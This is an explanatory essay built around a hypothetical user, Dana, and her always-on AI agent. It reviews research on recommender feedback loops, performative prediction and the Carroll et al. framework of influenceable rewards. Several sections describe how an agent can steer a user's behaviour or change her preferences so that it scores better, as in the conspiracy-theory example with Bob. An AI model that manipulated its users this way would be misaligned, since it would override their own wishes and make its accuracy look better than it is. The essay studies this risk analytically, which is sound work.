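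The sidebar thus avoided the problem of the agent that, after Dana's 60 days on A, needed another 60 days to notice the move. But bots have no tastes, so this method can't measure whether recommendations change people's tastes. The results also apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Earlier audits had found that blindly following recommendations led to increasingly extreme content, while records of real users suggested that people mostly reached such content in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, used a simulation to reconcile the two findings. If most real users pass over extreme videos, the recommender learns to show fewer, but an audit that follows every recommendation doesn't provide that correction.

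The direction of any drift also depends on what the company rewards. A study led by Mert Can Cakmak found that YouTube's short-video recommender tends to move viewers from politics towards entertainment, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025).

### Slanted recommendations for 23 minutes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions. It reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that resembled YouTube. Participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

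*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the first three experiments. Participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each of the next videos from four recommendations. Some participants got recommendations that mostly shared the point of view of the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on their opinions.

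This is good evidence that one session of slanted videos doesn't change most people's political views by much. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't address long exposure or people who are unusually easy to influence.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer exposure. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and a feed that was ordered by an algorithm and included posts from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Beforehand, 24% of them had used the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one.

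These are the changes, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
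| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except the last, which narrowly missed significance, and none of the changes from switching it off were significant. Across all questions on policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved them by 0.02. Switching it on or off did not affect party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

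Switching the algorithm off therefore did not reverse the kind of change that switching it on had caused. However, the two columns describe different people. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers couldn't observe whether a person's views would change back. People who had chosen the chronological feed might also have been easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other measured characteristics didn't explain the result, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

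A plausible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists, whose posts would then appear in the chronological feed too. In a smaller group that installed a browser extension, people whom the researchers had switched to the algorithm had 60% more conservative posts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. This is the clearest field evidence here of a loop in which recommendations change a person's behaviour and that behaviour changes what they see later.

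An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This may be because the experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, after it had already influenced whom people chose to follow.

### Why the simulations and the field results differ

The simulations often measure interests or choices, while the experiments on YouTube and X focused on political opinions. The results disagree less when only choices are compared. Personalised podcasts changed what people listened to, and slanted recommendations changed what they watched. If an agent infers priorities from behaviour, and its drafts change Dana's work more than they change her values, it will overestimate how much she has come to care about A.

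The simulations of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues also leave out influences from the rest of a person's life. Let d be how much more Dana cares about A than she would have without her agent. Suppose that each week the agent's drafts add a fixed amount g. Her existing extra interest leads her to engage more with A, which adds h × d, and the rest of her life pulls her back by r × d. Then

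d next week = d + g + h × d − r × d

If r is greater than h, d settles at g/(r − h). With g = 1, h = 0.05 and r = 0.10, d settles at 20. If r is zero, as in the simulations, d grows without limit.

Short experiments would detect only a small part of even the limited effect. In this example, d reaches 5% of its final value after a week (d = 1) and about 30% after seven weeks (d ≈ 6). The numbers are invented, but they show how a null result after 23 minutes can be consistent with a substantial effect after a year.

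User choice also weakens the loop on real platforms, because people can ignore a recommendation, search for something else or leave. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users had to choose an item at every step.

Finally, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If recommendations shifted 5% of users by one standard deviation and nobody else, the average shift would be 0.05 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that, more than took part in Liu and colleagues' four experiments combined. On X, Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Even from a reliable average, Dana couldn't tell whether her agent had influenced her.

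### A menu and an agent

A recommender offers several items, and the user can pass over the ones they don't want. An always-on agent does the work before Dana has chosen anything. She can reject its draft for A, but she can't choose a draft for B that it never wrote. The correction that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe depends on people passing over some recommendations and choosing something else, so it would be weaker with an always-on agent.

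The agent may also control more of what reaches its user than YouTube does. YouTube viewers still hear about videos from friends and other websites, whereas Dana's agent might sort her email, summarise her meetings and plan her week, all on the assumption that B matters less. A message that would have revived her interest in B could end up at the bottom of a summary. In the example above, this would lower r, the pull from the rest of her life. If r fell from 0.10 to 0.06, d would settle at 100 instead of 20, and if r fell below 0.05, d would never settle.

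A platform can also learn about a user from other users. If many gardeners like sailing, it can recommend sailing to a gardener who has never seen a sailing video. It can also measure its own influence by giving thousands of users a different feed, as Facebook did. Dana's agent can compare her only with herself at other times, when her deadlines and circumstances were different too. Learning only from Dana does protect her from being pushed towards the average user's tastes, although the language model may have default assumptions of its own.

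The agent has some advantages over a recommender. Because there are only two projects, it can try the neglected one now and then with little downside. It can record what it offered as well as what Dana did, which Chaney and colleagues recommend for separating a system's influence from users' preferences. Dana can also explain in a sentence what a recommender would have to infer from many clicks.

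YouTube's sidebar also shows that a system with a long history of someone can still respond quickly when they change. But someone might watch 30 videos in a few days, while Dana's agent would need a month to make 30 daily observations of her work. To adapt as quickly, it would need to give recent days more weight or get better evidence from each day.

The experiment on X suggests that stopping the drafts for A might not be enough to find out what Dana would want without them. By then, the agent's work may have led to meetings, collaborators and deadlines for A, much as X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts. Dana would keep working on A because of those commitments, even after the drafts stopped. The agent would have to wait until the commitments ended, or allow for them when it read her log.

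## What happens when a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts?

If Dana's agent expects her to spend most of next week on A, it prepares material for A, which makes her more likely to work on A. The forecast helps make itself true. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a traffic service reports a clear road and drivers switch to it until it fills up. Both are examples of *performative prediction*, in which a deployed predictor changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the subject and developed its mathematics in *Performative Prediction*.

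The worry that a prediction will change what it predicts is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a later survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds continuously to it. If the forecast and the outcome both range from 0 to 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. That line must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at least once.

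### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning normally treats the data as coming from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a predictor with settings θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the predictor's loss, or error, on an observation z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

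PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Companies usually deal with changing data by *repeated retraining*. They deploy a predictor, collect the data that follow, fit the best predictor to those data and deploy that one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A *stable point* is a predictor that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best one for the data it produces. An *optimal point* is a predictor with the lowest performative risk. Finding one requires judging every candidate on the data it would produce, which means deploying the candidate or modelling its effects.

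### From 0.3 to 0.6

Suppose that since her move to B, Dana would spend 0.3 of her working time on A if she had no agent. The agent predicts that the share will be θ and prepares that much of the work for A. The drafts draw her in, and the actual share becomes

share on A = 0.3 + 0.5θ

The agent first predicts 0.3, the share of her time Dana spent on A before the agent did anything. Dana then spends 0.45 of her time on A. The agent retrains and predicts 0.45, and she spends 0.525. The next round gives 0.5625, and the sequence settles at 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The agent's prediction is now right, and Dana is spending twice as much time on A as she would have without it.

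### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, meaning that moving θ by one unit changes the distribution of the data by at most ε. The change is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of earth. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference between the shares of "yes" in the two distributions, so ε is 0.5 in Dana's case.

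*Strong convexity* means that the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. Any set of data then has one best prediction, and a small change in the data can't move it far. *Smoothness* means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit change in the prediction or the data, so slightly different data can't pull the prediction much harder.

Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ or less. For squared error, (y − θ)², both β and γ are 2, so the distance shrinks if ε is below 1. Dana's agent starts 0.3 away from the stable point and halves the distance with each round, to 0.15, then 0.075.

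Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the loss is linear in θ and the prediction jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly it affects the data. In another of their examples, the response has a threshold. In Dana's case, this would mean that if the agent prepares at least half of A, she regards it as taken care of and spends no time on it; otherwise, she spends all her time on it. The agent predicts 1, observes 0, predicts 0, observes 1, and repeats this cycle indefinitely.

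A threshold in the other direction gives two stable points. Suppose Dana spends 0.2 of her time on A when the agent prepares less than half, and 0.8 when it prepares more than half. An agent that starts by predicting 0.4 ends at 0.2, and one that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.8, so two agents can end with different predictions about Dana that are both perfectly accurate.

### What accuracy can't reveal

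At the stable point, Dana's log is consistent with the agent's predictions, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Accuracy here means agreement with what she does now, and the 0.3 that she would have done otherwise never appears in the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true ones.

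The same problem arises in medicine, where it can injure people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) considers models that influence treatment by predicting patients' outcomes. A model can rank patients well after deployment because doctors' decisions bring about the outcomes it predicted, even if those decisions harm the patients. A helpful model can appear to get worse because doctors prevent the outcomes it predicted. The paper also proves that if a model's predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after deployment, the model hasn't improved treatment decisions.

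That last result suggests looking for the agent's influence in the first week after it starts preparing work, before it is retrained. Its prediction of 0.3 was right before it started and 0.15 too low immediately afterwards. Retraining then corrected the prediction, which removed the only sign of influence. Even that sign is ambiguous, since Dana might have had a deadline for A that week. If an agent starts acting on the day she installs it, there is no earlier period to compare with.

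The agent may also see an unrepresentative part of Dana's life. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that influence a sample, such as an app's existing users, as well as the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. The paper also reports a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For Dana, the sample would be the hours she spends at the computer with the agent's drafts open. Those hours could match the forecast closely while she spends her evenings sketching ideas for B on paper.

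### Why the best-scoring prediction is 1

So far the agent has only reacted to its data. Suppose instead that a designer tunes it to have the lowest possible error after deployment, and scores it hour by hour. Let Y be 1 if Dana spends the hour on A and 0 if she doesn't, and let p be the chance that she does. Under squared error, the expected loss is

p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = p − 2pθ + θ²

Since p = 0.3 + 0.5θ, this becomes

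0.3 + 0.5θ − 0.6θ − θ² + θ² = 0.3 − 0.1θ

The loss falls as θ rises, so the best-scoring prediction is the maximum, θ = 1. The agent then prepares only A, and Dana spends 0.8 of her time on it.

| Prediction θ | Dana's share on A | Error in the share | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
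| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The wrong prediction of her share has a lower loss than the exactly right one because it changes her behaviour and makes her hours easier to guess. The loss is the squared error in the share plus p(1 − p), the unavoidable uncertainty about any single hour. At θ = 0.6, the prediction is exactly right, so the squared error is zero and the loss is 0.24. At θ = 1, the squared error is 0.04, but the uncertainty falls to 0.16, so the loss is 0.20.

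Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects into *learning*, which means fitting the existing data, and *steering*, which means moving to data that are easier to fit. If the agent predicts 0.6 and considers switching to 1, its loss on current data would rise from 0.24 to 0.4. But deploying the new prediction changes Dana's behaviour, which lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.2. An agent that only refits its past data would therefore never switch to 1, while one that tries new predictions and keeps whichever scores best would.

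*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes the commercial version of this problem, in which a platform makes its predictions come true by changing its users' behaviour, and considers whether this could hide poor predictive ability. In Dana's case it could, because a program that always predicted A would get the best score in the table without having learnt anything about her.

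The score rewards predictability, whether or not that means more of A. If Dana's share had been 0.2 + 0.5θ, the loss would be 0.2 + 0.1θ, and the best prediction would be 0. The agent would prepare nothing for A and leave her at 0.2, the share she would choose on her own. If the drafts affect her this much, the best prediction switches from 0 to 1 once the share she would choose alone passes 0.25. An objective like this can therefore leave one user's behaviour unchanged and shift another's a long way, even if the two start out nearly alike.

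Changing the scoring helps only partly. If the agent compared its prediction with Dana's total over many weeks, the uncertainty about single hours would average out. The loss would be close to (0.3 − 0.5θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.6. That removes the reward for steering her to 0.8, but the agent would still double her time on A. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the best prediction is about 0.82 and Dana's share is about 0.71.

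Squared error and the logarithmic score are both *strictly proper* scoring rules, meaning that an honest forecast scores best when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any such rule, there are cases where the best-scoring prediction differs from the one that comes true. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two almost always differ.

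### Effects that build up over months

Dana's response in these examples is immediate, and depends only on the latest prediction. Habits and commitments take longer. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the predictor. In one of their versions, the population moves part of the way towards its eventual response in every round. If Dana moves a tenth of the way each week, then

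share this week = 0.9 × last week's share + 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.5θ)

If the agent predicts each week that she will do what she did the week before, her share of time on A rises from 0.3 to about 0.45 after three months, 0.52 after six and 0.58 after a year, approaching the same 0.6. The agent's error is never more than 0.015. Someone who checked its forecasts every week would find them very accurate all year, even though her time on A nearly doubled.

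Slow responses also make convergence harder to guarantee. Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the effect of the previous data as well as that of the predictor. For squared error, ε has to be below 0.5 instead of 1. In their example, predictions grow without limit above that value. The predictor copies the last outcome, so the past affects the next outcome both directly and through the prediction. Meeting the condition guarantees convergence, but some responses converge without meeting it. Dana's weekly example breaks the condition because 0.9 of last week's share carries over, yet it still settles.

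Another method keeps the same predictor until the population has finished responding, then retrains it. It needs fewer rounds of retraining in some settings but usually takes longer overall.

### How often should the agent act on what it learns?

An agent can revise its estimate of Dana's priorities every hour, but the revisions can affect her only if they change what it prepares for her. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2020) compares deploying a new predictor after every observation (*greedy* deployment) with collecting many observations before each deployment (*lazy* deployment). Both methods converge to the stable point under the usual conditions. In the paper's simulations, greedy deployment did better when predictions had weak effects on the data, and lazy deployment did better when the effects were strong.

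The research treats fast convergence as a success because a bank, for example, wants to stop adjusting to its applicants' reactions. Dana has less reason to want it, because at the stable point the agent has doubled her time on A. If the agent kept its preparation at 0.3 for three months, her share would stay at 0.45 instead of approaching 0.6. Keeping preparation unchanged for a long period also makes changes that come from Dana easier to see. If her share fell from 0.45 to 0.35 during those months, the agent's latest forecasts could not be the reason, although slow effects of its earlier work might be. The drawback is that the agent would keep preparing too much for A until the period ended.

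### Searching for the optimum

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how far apart stable and optimal points can be. An earlier theorem by Perdomo and colleagues limits the distance between them, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. For Dana, the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

A stable point can even have the highest performative risk of all. If Dana's share is 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining converges to 0.5, where her behaviour is as hard to guess as a coin toss. The agent's loss there is 0.25, higher than for any other prediction. Predicting either 0 or 1 would give a loss of 0.2.

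The optimum is easier to find when the performative risk is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, because an agent can keep moving in whichever direction lowers the loss. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex up to ε = γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, as long as the distributions blend in a suitable way. Yes-or-no outcomes with a straight-line response, like Dana's, meet that requirement. Her ε is exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so her curve is the straight line 0.3 − 0.1θ. Above the threshold, the curve can be hill-shaped, with a low point at each end.

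Their proposed method has two stages. In the first, the agent would prepare randomly chosen amounts for A and fit a line to the shares that followed, to estimate the 0.5. It would also prepare nothing for a while, to observe the 0.3. In the second stage, it would calculate the best prediction from the two numbers. In a simulation of credit scoring, this method took a few thousand observations, while a general search method that didn't model the response had not fully converged after a million.

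The same two numbers would also help a designer who wanted the agent to influence Dana less, because they separate her own behaviour from the agent's effect on it. But they can mislead if the agent divides a fixed amount of work between A and B. Preparing nothing for A then means preparing everything for B, so the 0.3 may already include a push towards B. For example, half of Dana's hours might follow the mix the agent prepares, while she would choose A for 0.6 of the other half. A's share of her hours would then be 0.5θ + 0.5 × 0.6, which is the same line as before, but here the stable point of 0.6 is what she would do on her own. The designer could distinguish the two cases only by observing a period in which the agent helped with neither project.

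### Power over one user

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the strength of these effects to measure a firm's power. It defines performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by any action available to it. An investigator can estimate this without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve, and the measured effect of any single action gives a lower limit. Compared with preparing nothing for A, the figure for Dana's agent is half of her working time.

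Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's power limits how much it can gain by steering, so a firm with no power can only learn. In their model of a market, power rises when a firm can tailor its decisions to individuals and falls when people have other options, reaching zero when two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services.

By those standards, an always-on agent is in a strong position, because it tailors everything to one person and a rival without its months of memory is a poor substitute. Dana would probably be less exposed if she could take the agent's records to a competitor. But the result about competition comes from a simple theoretical model, and in practice two agents could both prefer users who are easy to predict.

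### When Dana changes for reasons of her own

Most of this theory assumes that the data change only because of the predictor. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine that kind of change with change from outside:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the predictor doesn't affect, and αₜ is its weight at time t. A larger αₜ relaxes the limit on sensitivity because the predictor affects less of the data. But if Pₜ keeps moving, so does the stable point, and the agent has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra loss from retraining, compared with always being at the stable point, grows no faster than the total distance that point has moved.

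The paper's credit-scoring simulation shows both effects. Giving more weight to the outside part of the data reduced the extra loss when that part stayed fixed, but increased the loss when it jumped at random every round. Retraining on recent data can thus work for a user whose priorities drift slowly or switch once, but not for one whose priorities change unpredictably from week to week.

Suppose Dana loses interest in A, and the share of time she would choose to spend on it alone falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If she responds to the agent's drafts as before, the stable point falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The agent predicts 0.6, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, so it adjusts to most of the change within a few rounds, much faster than an agent that gives equal weight to every day since the start. Yet even after it has caught up completely, Dana spends twice as much time on A as she would have chosen alone, because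 faster updating corrects staleness but doesn't reduce the agent's effect on her behaviour.

### One person and a language model

The convergence theorem assumes a limit on sensitivity, and nobody knows Dana's sensitivity. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to check in practice that a fixed response exists, let alone how sensitive it is. Estimating it for one person would be slow. Suppose her daily share on A varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the days are independent. To estimate her sensitivity of 0.5 to within about 0.1 either way, the agent would need around 144 days if it alternated between preparing nothing for A and preparing everything for A. If it alternated between shares of 0.4 and 0.8, which she would find less disruptive, it would need about 900 days, and she would probably have changed again by then.

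The agent's ordinary log may not be enough either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) argues that learning how predictions affect outcomes requires a record of both. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the effect may still not be identifiable from those records if the predictions are a smooth, deterministic function of the other data. An agent that always bases its preparation on Dana's recent work has this problem. When she works on A after the agent predicts A, the cause may be the agent's drafts or whatever led it to predict A.

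A smooth response is also a stronger assumption for one person than for a crowd. If a thousand people each have their own threshold, their average response can change gradually, but Dana may simply open a draft or ignore it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that standard models of how individuals respond produce sharp jumps in behaviour. Dana's response may also change with experience. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people change how they prompt a language model as they learn to use it, and become less willing to use it after seeing its mistakes. The same forecast could affect Dana differently in March and in September.

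*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a weaker kind of stability that can hold despite such complications. It applies to a whole sequence of predictions, and the data can depend on all the earlier ones. A sequence is stable if no single fixed prediction would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. In the case where Dana drops A as soon as the agent prepares half of it, an agent that switched at random between slightly under a half and exactly a half would come close to being stable in this sense. Her work would still swing between nothing but A and no A at all, so this kind of stability wouldn't help her.

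Convexity is the hardest condition to apply to a language-model agent, because the agent's user model is a page of notes, with no parameters θ in which a loss could be convex. We can instead describe the agent by what it predicts. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this allows convergence without convexity in the parameters. For Dana's agent, the equivalent of a prediction would be the share of its work that it prepares for A, whatever is in its notes. But an agent that rewrites its notes isn't minimising squared error or any other stated loss, so the theorem doesn't establish that it will settle.

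Research on language models that learn from their own output is closer to the agent's situation, though it concerns training rather than notes. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise this kind of training. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly report that retraining a generative model converges if a small enough share of the new training data comes from its earlier versions. Dana's agent likewise could correct itself only if the log didn't contain too much of its own work.

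Lee and Zrnic describe the assumptions of smoothness, convexity and limited sensitivity as fairly restrictive, even for the large populations the theory is meant for. The danger to Dana depends on a much weaker assumption. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a continuous response to forecasts is enough for some forecast to come true once its effects are included. An agent that reached such a forecast, even by a lucky guess in its notes, would be accurate about her and have no reason to change it.

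## If an agent can change what its user wants, which wants should it serve?

Dana switched from working on A to working on B in June, but her agent kept drafting for A every night. In December she told it that she wanted to work on A, which matched the agent's notes. If the drafts caused the change, the agent has to choose between serving what she wanted in June and what she wanted in December. More data about her won't settle that choice, because she was sincere both times and the two preferences require the agent to do different things.

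*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem mathematically. It compares eight rules for deciding which wants count, and concludes that each one either encourages influence the person might object to or forbids most useful help. Philosophers have long debated the same question for people making their own choices, and their answers imply different actions for Dana's agent.

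### A reward that the agent can change

Designers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function R stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge what the agent does, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions affect which θ comes next:

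T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = chance of reaching state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a

A person in one cognitive state can also judge what the agent should do when they are in another. In June, Dana has an opinion about how the agent should treat her in December, but by December she may disagree with it. The model represents both opinions, but a designer still has to decide which one to use.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with a policy of doing nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of θ that would follow if the agent never acted. A policy *influences* the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. If even one optimal policy did not, the designer could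 choose it and still do as well on the objective.

This definition includes side effects. Dana's agent might draft for A only because the drafts are useful, and gain nothing from her growing attachment to A. It would still have an influence incentive if all the best ways of being useful changed what she wants. Applying the definition also requires knowing how Dana would have changed without the agent, which is hard to measure for one person.

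### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. These are his ratings of each action:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each given from the state he is in at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 at first and then gains 100 per step, which comes to

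−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

The total from converting Bob is larger than 10H once H reaches 3, when the totals are 100 and 30. A system with at least three steps left will therefore convert him, although he initially wanted never to see such material, even if he became a believer.

One objection is that Bob would have rated the idea much lower than −100 if he really hated it, given all the years he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to compensate, and the two Bobs would outbid each other forever.

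The same objective can favour a change that both versions of a person oppose. Suppose someone rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and at 25 and 20 after it. Both versions prefer inaction, but the system changes the person anyway because the changed version rates everything higher. If a designer judged Dana's agent by her daily satisfaction score, the agent could also raise that score by making her a more generous rater.

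Bob's numbers aren't enough to determine what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She dislikes exercise until she has started, and then she wants more of it. Many people would protect Bob but nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action can do both, so the designer has to judge which changes are good for people.

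### Holding people to their first wants

A designer could try to remove the incentive to change what a person wants by judging the system's actions by what the person wanted at the start. A system that began with natural Bob would then leave him alone, but one that began with influenced Bob would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state and wanted them to stop, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

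Something similar may have happened to Dana. Her agent learned in the spring that she wanted A, and when she moved to B, its drafts drew her back to A. If she had installed the agent in June, it would have learned that she wanted B and might have kept her on B instead. It is hard to see why the installation date should determine which project she ends up with.

Relearning what Dana wants every month may not help. Once influenced, Bob would say he wanted more conspiracy theories if asked again. Dana's monthly answers might likewise shift from B to A as the drafts influenced her, and after each update the agent would treat the drafts that caused the shift as good work. Retraining can pick up changes that the agent didn't cause, but it can't reverse a change that the person now endorses.

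An agent that serves a person's original wants can also push them away from those wants. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10. An assistant serving his original ambition would still encourage him to remain a poet. The example shows that an agent can have a reason to change a person's wants even if it keeps serving the original ones. Carroll and colleagues add that there is no limit to how unhappy the person could end up.

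### Why a short horizon is no cure

Bob was safe from a system that looked only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about longer horizons for a person with two possible sets of wants, in a finite world without chance events. Only the agent can move the person from the first set to the second, and nothing can move them back. Suppose that for some positive ε,

average reward per step after the change − best average without it > ε

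where both averages are over the long run and the person rates each step as it happens. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the total reward will change the person.

The proof works because the cost of the change is temporary and the gain continues. If drawing Dana away from B cost 60 points in complaints, and she then rated the agent half a point higher every day, the agent would break even after 120 days. An agent that planned a month ahead would leave her alone, and one that planned a year ahead would not. A larger cost would only lengthen the horizon needed. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who goes back to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but his case works in the same way.)

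A short planning horizon keeps an agent from using slow forms of influence and gives it less time to benefit from fast ones, but it also leaves out the long-term harm that influence can do. Clickbait, for example, gets more engagement now but disillusions users later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, though a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted. Dana's agent has a similar short-term problem. If it optimizes only for her reaction tomorrow morning, it will probably draft for A, where it has months of material, and never produce the rough first drafts that would make it useful for B.

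A system can also plan further ahead than its designers think. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how much it would add to the user's predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that although such a system seems to make one decision at a time, repeatedly deploying it and retraining its predictions on the results is a standard method for long-term planning. With accurate enough predictions, this process will reach the best long-term policy. If Dana's agent chose each night's task by how many drafts she would use that quarter, it could end up planning for the quarter.

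### Eight ways to decide whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives differ in which version of the person evaluates the agent:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | They are the one living through that moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
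| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Gives no credit for winning them over | Locks in early wants, and can still change them, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had without the agent | Allows for ordinary growth | Ignores improvements the agent could help with, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how their wants develop | Rules out influence | Often leaves little to do but nothing, and forbids welcome changes |
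| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Removes the reward for long-term schemes | Allows clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Works if the designer is right | Somebody has to choose, and the agent may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the agent could bring about | Leaves no version worse off than without the agent | Often permits only inaction |

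In the examples, an agent that maximises real-time reward converts Bob but leaves Derek alone. If Bob starts in his natural state, an agent that maximises initial, natural-shifts or myopic reward instead converts Derek and leaves Bob alone. An agent that maximises final reward harms both. The constrained objective and ParetoUD protect both but also leave Diana on her couch.

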